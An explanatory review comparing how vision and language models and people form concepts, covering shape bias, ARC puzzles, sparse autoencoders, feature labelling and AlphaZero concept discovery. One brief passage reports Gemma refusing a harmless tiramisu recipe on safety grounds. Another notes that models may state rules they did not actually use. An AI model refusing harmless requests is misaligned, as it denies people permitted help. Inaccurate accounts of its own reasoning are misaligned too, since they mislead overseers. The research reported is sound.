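shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of pictures the network classifies by shape, and N_texture is the number it classifies by texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports scores of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. The network's design does not explain its low score, because the same architecture learned to use shape when Geirhos trained it on pictures with altered textures.

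Later researchers found problems with the test. The score ignores every picture on which the network follows neither cue. A network that goes by shape on 10 pictures out of 1,000 and by texture on another 10 scores 50%, as does one that goes by shape on 400 and by texture on 400. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the score for hiding such differences. The texture also covered the background of the altered pictures, which gave it an advantage over shape. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) removed the background texture, every model it tested preferred shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining on altered pictures did.

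Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. These researchers removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They removed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges, and shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture, and 83% when the squares came from a three-by-three grid, which breaks up the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for the 20 people tested.

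The older network therefore depended mainly on small pieces of shape. Modern training raised the figure for the same architecture from 28% to 62%, and the networks most like people had learned from pictures paired with text. Yet *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks favour texture when the cues conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. These results are compatible, since a network might follow texture when it is misleading but still recognise objects when it is missing.

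### Learning a new category from pictures

People can learn a new category from a handful of examples. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared this ability with that of neural networks. For the study, 91 people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with different tastes, which they had to work out for themselves. Each person saw 120 different pictures from THINGS, one at a time, and learned after each choice whether it was right. For some participants, one dinosaur wanted metallic things and the other wanted non-metallic things. For others, the dinosaurs' preferences depended on how closely the picture related to food or to animals.

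Another 82 people learned a continuous relation. In each of 60 rounds, they chose one of two pictures to earn points, and pictures with more of the hidden property were worth more points. A very metallic object might be worth 90 points and a slightly metallic one 30.

For each new picture, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to a network's activations for the earlier pictures and their correct answers, and used it to predict the next answer. They then tested how well these predictions matched what people chose, including their mistakes. The measure was McFadden's R²:

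R² = 1 − L_network / L_random

L is the sum of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability a predictor gave to the option the person chose. Random guessing between two options gives 0.69 per choice. If a network gave 60% to every option people chose, L would be 0.51 per choice and R² would be 0.26. A network no better than guessing has an R² of 0.

Demircan and colleagues listed 77 networks in their abstract for a December 2024 conference and 86 in the fuller version of the paper. All but one of the 86 predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the points task. In the category task, 14 CLIP models predicted people's choices better than the properties the researchers had used to set the right answers. To do this, a network must predict some of people's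 errors as well as their correct choices.

Networks trained on more pictures also matched people better (a correlation of 0.52), as did larger networks (0.48). Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that network size made little consistent difference to odd-one-out choices. To check whether CLIP's advantage came only from its huge training set, Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data with different objectives. CLIP's objective still did better than one that used pictures alone, and a combination of the two did best. The comparison was not perfectly equal, though, because the captions used in CLIP's objective contain extra information.

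In the fuller version of the paper, none of three methods for training networks to imitate human judgements consistently improved their predictions of people's choices. The conference abstract reports an improvement from one of them. AligNet, which improved networks' classification of unfamiliar pictures, was not among the three. A network's odd-one-out score had a correlation of only 0.54 with how well it predicted people's choices in these tasks. A higher correlation might be expected, because the researchers took both the pictures and the hidden properties from the odd-one-out research. Similarity judgements are therefore only a partial guide to how a network will generalise.

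### Category boundaries and typical members

People see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models to see whether they reflect both the categories people use and how typical people consider each member. The researchers used 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings that psychologists collected from people in the 1970s.

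To test category boundaries, the researchers grouped the models' embeddings into clusters and compared these with the human categories. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a much older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

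The typicality test compared people's ratings of how typical an item such as "robin" is of its category with how close the item was to the category name "bird" in each model's embeddings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The models could tell birds from furniture, but their embeddings reflected little of how typical people consider different birds.

Shani and colleagues suggest this happens because models compress categories more than people do, and lose detail that people use for flexible reasoning. As evidence, they scored each grouping on how much an item's group reveals about which item it is, plus how widely the items within each group spread out. A lower score counts as more efficient, and the models' groupings scored lower than the human ones. However, they formed the models' groupings with k-means, an algorithm designed to reduce spread within groups,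 so part of the models' advantage came from the method.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models a description, such as one of the moon, and asked for the matching word. Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check that the model was not just copying, the researchers showed it a description with a meaningless label and then asked about the same description. The model repeated the label when it had no other examples, but gave the right word more often as they added correct examples of other concepts.

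The activations produced by these descriptions placed objects in the correct human category 90.6% of the time. They also predicted people's ratings on scales such as the speed of animals, with a strong correlation (above 0.5) on 48 of 52 scales. They were less accurate on odd-one-out choices, matching people's choices 52.4% of the time, where the maximum was about 67.7%. They were least accurate when people had judged mainly by colour or texture, which a model may be unable to learn fully from text.

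These results conflict with those of Shani and colleagues less directly than the conclusions suggest. A model could rank animals correctly by speed without placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. How researchers obtain the representation also matters, and Xu and colleagues used full descriptions with examples rather than single words. They caution that models may not use these representations when writing ordinary text.

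### Right answers from unintended rules

Much of the evidence on unintended rules comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the 480 puzzles, while people solved 73%.

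Beger and colleagues asked the solvers to state their rules as well as their answers, and judged whether each rule used the intended concept. The models in the table received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Puzzles answered correctly | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
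| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to pick the second smallest of the colour numbers that occurred least often, which happened to give the correct answer. If a row's colours are numbered 1, 2, 3, both rules give 2. If they are numbered 3, 1, 2, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 2. People's rules generally mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and numbers less often.

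The gap between models and people may be smaller than it appears in the table. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people used unintended rules in all of these cases, their share of unintended rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's, though that is an extreme assumption. It is also uncertain whether the models used the rules they stated. Their answers matched those rules in over 90% of the cases examined, but a model could reach an answer another way and then state a rule that fits it.

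ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have encountered it in training. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore created 1,600 new puzzles for the same concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. More grids make it harder to succeed with a rule that only sometimes works. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its correct answers had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, which indicates that it had learned some rules reliably. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and worst on counting (33%).

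The researchers also tested whether puzzles of the same type produced more similar activations in the model than puzzles of different types. At the layer with the clearest grouping, they did in 73.4% of comparisons when puzzles were sorted by operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and in 64.5% when they were sorted by ConceptARC concept. Chance would give 50%. The model would thus tend to place "recolour whatever is inside the box" closer to other recolouring puzzles than to other puzzles about inside and outside. People might do the same. An annotator who chose from the 16 concept names identified the intended one for 97% of the puzzles, but this doesn't show that people would group them by concept unprompted.

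### Defining a concept and applying it

For a person, a good definition is strong evidence of understanding, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. GPT-4o, one of the seven models in that 2025 study, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

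The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked whether something was an example. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the errors on these yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1.

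The study did not formally test people on the same questions. Its researchers instead present errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for errors about rhyme, but less so for the psychology questions, where models had to identify biases in Reddit posts. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also fail to recognize it in a post.

In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, extended the test to newer models and to the rules of ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle as usual, a model had to do five other things:

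- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They solved 63–89% of the standard puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on only 21–58%. They passed all five on 1–8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

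Requiring five successes lowers anyone's score. A solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five more often than they would have if their successes were independent, probably because some puzzles are easier than others on every test. The researchers kept a new puzzle only if at least one colleague who had not written it could solve it. But they did not give people the five extra tests, so nobody knows how well people would do.

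### Different concepts or difficult tests?

A model may fail a puzzle because its concepts differ from ours, or because it misreads the puzzle or misapplies the right rule. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as images, it solved 5.6% of them, or 29.2% when it could run Python code. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which would make an answer wrong even if the model had understood the concept. Accuracy therefore underestimates how often models find the human rule when the puzzles are images, though it overestimates this when they are text.

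The text format may also lead models to use unintended rules. If 3 stands for green and 2 for red, a model can treat green as larger than red, which is unlikely to occur to someone looking at colours. No one has tested whether people would use such rules if they also saw only numbers.

The number of examples also matters. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on their new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%. Qwen3.5-27B, given only three examples, did so in 23%. Additional examples rule out alternative rules. People may need fewer because they already expect rules to concern objects and their positions. A network that misses the intended rule after three examples may fail only because it lacks these expectations, and could still learn the rule from more examples.

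An unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. Some of the pairs that PotARCin marks as invalid could follow another rule that also fits the examples, and chess programs have found sound ideas that no grandmaster had a name for. But a model with a coherent alternative concept should apply it consistently. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's program with its answers on the other PotARCin tests. On the standard ARC puzzles, when the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Most of these errors contradicted a rule the model had written correctly, which suggests that the models applied a concept unreliably rather than holding a different one.

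*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then separately classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so about 2% of the time. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 got about 24% of the classification questions wrong and failed 52% of the editing tasks. It may have had stable concepts that differed from the human ones, although some of the human labels are open to dispute, especially those for psychological biases.

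## Finding and naming features inside a model

Similarity judgements and tests on new cases show how a model sorts things, but not which parts of its activations stand for which concepts. To find out, researchers try to break activations into parts and name each one. Most neurons, the individual entries of an activation, don't match a single concept, even though they seem the obvious parts to start with.

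### Starting from a list of human concepts

Early methods began with concepts that people had already named. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and textures. For each neuron in an image classifier, the researchers marked the regions where it responded strongly and looked for the outlined concept that overlapped them most. The score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered, so 30 shared pixels out of 100 gave a score of 0.3. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that the method can find only concepts that someone has outlined in pictures.

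Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, represent concepts as directions in a network's activations instead of as individual neurons. To find the direction for stripes, researchers give the network striped pictures and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector is the direction that leads most directly from the random side to the striped side. For each of a set of zebra pictures, they then calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 90 of 100 pictures, stripes get a score of 0.9 for zebras.

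A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, is built to base its answers on concepts that people choose. For example, given a picture of a bird, it first predicts concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct a wrong one, which may change the answer. However, people have to list the concepts and label the training pictures, and they may leave out a concept needed to identify the species.

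### Why one neuron has several meanings

Without such a list, researchers could name each neuron after what activates it, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

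One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features apply to any one piece of text, so they rarely interfere with one another.

Neurons can also have mixed meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The network has to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron turns on only in A, the network is always right in A but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations. Its average loss (lower is better) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron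 with two meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from the activations themselves. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activation. With x for the activation, f for the list of strengths and x̂ for the rebuilt activation, the equations are:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

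x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present with some positive strength. Training minimises this loss:

loss = Σ (x_j − x̂_j)² + λ Σ f_i

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight.

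Without their third entries, the activations for the sparrow, hammer and kettle in the earlier example are (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−8, 6), and neither neuron stands for one kind of thing. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three features, with offsets of zero and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder. The table gives the strength of each feature for these three objects and for a kettle shaped like a bird.

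| Feature | Direction | Sparrow (3, 4) | Hammer (4, −3) | Bird-shaped kettle (−5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| tool | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| kitchen | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the bird-shaped kettle, the encoder computes 0.6 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 5 for "bird", −10 for "tool", and 10 for "kitchen". ReLU turns the −10 into 0. The decoder then adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and 10 × (−0.8, 0.6), which gives (−5, 10) again. Two neurons can represent three features here because "tool" and "kitchen" point in opposite directions. This fails for a whisk, which is both a tool and a kitchen item, because the two directions would cancel out.

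Without the penalty, the autoencoder could also describe the sparrow as 5 of "bird", 2 of "tool" and 2 of "kitchen", since the last two cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the sparrow perfectly, but with λ at 0.1 the simple one has a loss of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths slightly, because lowering "bird" from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead. Paulo and Belrose (2026) kept 32 in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

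Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded in the same way. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, which suggests the feature was not an accident of one training run. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with versions rebuilt from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

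### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder produces directions without names, so researchers collect texts that activate a feature, often the ones that activate it most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They then test whether the resulting name predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write a description of each feature and then use only that description to predict the feature's strength on unseen tokens. The predictions correlated with the true strengths much better for features than for neurons. One of the researchers also rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He was confident of a consistent meaning for the median feature sample but could not suggest any for the median neuron.

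Predicting exact strengths is slow and expensive, so many researchers use two simpler tests from EleutherAI, a research group. In detection, a language model reads a feature's description and a few texts, then judges which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the tokens on which the feature is active.

### Can people see what a feature responds to?

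In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dictionary features in three experiments. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully. They built their dictionaries with matrix factorisation, which also rewrites activations as sums of dictionary items. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most, learned ten features from those pictures and chose the feature that was most often the strongest.

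In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or feature and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strong examples. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Network | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original test | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| 2. Similar categories on both sides | ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
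| 3. Similar categories on both sides | VGG-16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The original test had a flaw. If the strong examples all show fish and the weak ones all show dogs, a participant can pick the new fish without noticing that the feature responds to scales. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones, or from related categories, where they could. They think this only partly solved the problem. Features were still easier to interpret than neurons, especially in the networks' deeper layers. They also influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, so they were not easier to interpret merely because they were unimportant. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, likewise found that principal components, the directions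 along which activations vary most, were easier to interpret than neurons.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparison. In a follow-up, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated an earlier version of the test but replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what a neuron responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 because they could rule out the new picture that looked more like the weak examples.

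The follow-up used harder tasks, with features from sparse autoencoders trained on six image networks. Participants saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where they thought it would respond in a new picture or described it in their own words. On a scale where random clicking scores 50 and the best possible click scores 100, typical scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks. Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but clicks were least accurate there, so feeling that one understands a feature is a poor substitute for a test. Features were easier to interpret in networks that grouped things into broad categories as people do, though six networks are too few to establish a general rule.

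### Looking beyond the strongest examples

A label can fit the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and still be wrong about the rest. If those examples are all pictures of dalmatians, the label "dog" fits every one. But if the neuron doesn't respond to other breeds, the label will often predict activity where there is none.

In the final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well a label's presence in a picture correlated with a neuron's activity across the full range of pictures. Paying people to check one label against 50,000 pictures would cost about $600. Instead, they used an image model to choose the most informative pictures for people to check, then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection.

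They also had to allow for careless raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Most concepts are rare, so even a small share of false alarms can outnumber the true sightings. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of pictures and three raters independently say they see it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is there is:

(0.77³ × 0.05) / (0.77³ × 0.05 + 0.23³ × 0.95) ≈ 0.66

If only two of the three see it, the probability falls to 0.15, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The researchers used these probabilities instead of votes, usually replacing the fixed 5% with the image model's estimate.

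These methods reduced the cost of checking 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. The best labelling method, the only one that fitted its labels to the whole range of a neuron's activity, reached a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Some scores may be low because the neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can fit. The study didn't test sparse autoencoder features, for which Oikarinen and colleagues think language models might write better labels.

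### Recognising a feature without naming it

When a label scores badly, either the label is poor or the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by testing features without labels. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that do not, even if nobody can put the difference into words. In their test, which resembles the odd-one-out task, a person sees five short texts and has to find the one that does not activate the feature.

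Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on 105 features from a small language model and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They know how such features tend to behave, so other readers might do worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well and badly on mostly the same features, with a correlation of 0.83, which suggests that a model can do much of this testing.

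Accuracy rose to 78% when the examples came from the top tenth of a feature's activity. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, four strongly and one weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, which suggests that a feature does more than mark whether a pattern is present. If that were all it did, strong and weak examples should look alike. A name based on the strongest examples may therefore miss much of what a feature responds to.

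### Automated, agent-written and expert labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected automated labels for 50 features of Gemma 2, a small Google model, and found 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's output, two were wrong, and three were hard to read. One label used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers described in 14.

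They then built an AI agent that could test its guesses by writing new examples and changing the feature's strength. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels with similar tools. A language model scored all the labels for 27 features.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
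| Automated method | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The average includes a third score, on which all three did about equally well. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts lost because the scoring penalises careful labels. For one feature, the automated label was just the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. More than 98% of a feature's activity comes from weaker examples, which are often messy, and an expert who tries to account for them writes a label that is harder to apply. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels also came to resemble the automated ones, because the scoring rewarded that style.

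However, the researchers set the criteria by which they judged the experts' labels better, and the experts had written their labels to meet those criteria. An accurate label is also of limited use if a reader cannot apply it. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so human readers or a stronger model might have made better use of the extra detail.

### What a feature does

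A label that predicts a feature's activity on new text shows that the feature correlates with a pattern in the text, but not what role the feature plays in the model. Bricken and colleagues note that an autoencoder, like a probe, could find a pattern that the model never uses. To test what role features play, they removed the Arabic feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held features at high strengths, and the model wrote text that matched the features' labels.

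A label can accurately describe a feature's input but miss its effect on the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by the words they make the model more likely to write. One such feature anticipated words related to applications. The expert who identified this scored 55% on detection, while an automated label that described only the preceding text scored 85.5%. Paulo and Belrose also report mostly negative results from an earlier attempt to run a model on feature strengths predicted from written descriptions instead of the real ones.

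Readable features are not reliably the most useful for steering, which is changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder's readability by how well a language model could label its features and predict their activity. They scored its usefulness by whether steering made the model write fluently about the intended concept while still following instructions.

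The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. If you picked two of the autoencoders at random, the more readable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among those with hundreds of features active at once.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised the average steering score for the smallest model from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale that goes up to 2. More readable autoencoders did not gain more from this selection (correlation −0.07). Both results compare whole autoencoders, so they don't rule out a closer link between readability and steering among features within the same autoencoder.

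## Concepts that have no ready word

A label can describe a feature only if its writer has words for what the feature responds to. Some of a network's concepts may match nothing that people have named. A label for one of these is likely to be vague or to name a familiar concept instead of the real one.

### What machines and people each know

Kim pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, one for machines' concepts and one for people's. Where they overlap, an existing word may be enough. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained only on games it played against itself.

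A concept that only people have can't explain a machine's decision, because the machine didn't use it. A machine may also misunderstand an instruction that relies on one. Kim compares such concepts to *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that is more than liking but less than love and that grows only with time. To explain the word fully to a foreigner, she would have to explain a lot of Korean culture.

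Concepts that only machines have are the hardest to explain. Kim's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can perhaps explain the move at length in hindsight, but they don't know how to apply the idea behind it elsewhere.

Even the overlap between human and machine concepts may be smaller than it looks. Researchers named one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say they would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's version of the concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet examined.

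Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that systems better than people at a task will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, although some people expect it to close as models improve. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern within a single chess model of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, encoded them with only 50–65% accuracy. However, the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form the test missed, as happened with the Othello network.

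### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts because programs have long outplayed the best people, and human knowledge of the game is well recorded. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts behind AlphaZero's plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, chooses one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations along which positions in the chosen line scored higher than the matching positions in the rejected lines. To keep each concept simple, they sought a direction with as few non-zero entries as possible. The activations in the example below are invented.

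| Position | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 5, 1) | (4, 3, 1) |
| After two moves | (3, 6, 1) | (3, 2, 2) |

The direction (0, 1, 0) works because it gives values of 5 and 6 to the preferred line and 3 and 2 to the rejected line. Neither of the other entries alone would separate the lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the comparison.

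They took their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then discarded most of the candidate concepts in two steps.

The researchers tested whether a concept was teachable using an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

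The researchers tested whether a concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This second step removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, and fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. A concept can pass the second step just because it is rare in the sample of human games, so passing doesn't prove that nobody has thought of it.

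### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

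| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but the evidence is limited. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

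The study also had no control group. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared concept examples with random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may therefore have learned only to look for strange, slow moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level already look for such moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

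One puzzle shows how hard it is to put the concepts into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many chess plans, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples.

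The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The grandmaster may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a different one that leads to some of the same moves.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating new words for such concepts that people and machines can share. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. To add a word, the researchers add one new list and train only that list, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example contains a request that uses the new word, an answer that shows the concept and an answer that doesn't. Training adjusts the list until the model favours answers that show the concept.

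In one experiment, the researchers tried to learn which answers Google's Gemma model rates highly. Gemma scored its own answers, and they trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" this word, but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. The training had not included the negated form, so the word could combine with ordinary English. But Gemma gave the two kinds of answer similar scores, averaging 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

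Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more fully on a newer Gemma model. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with new word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

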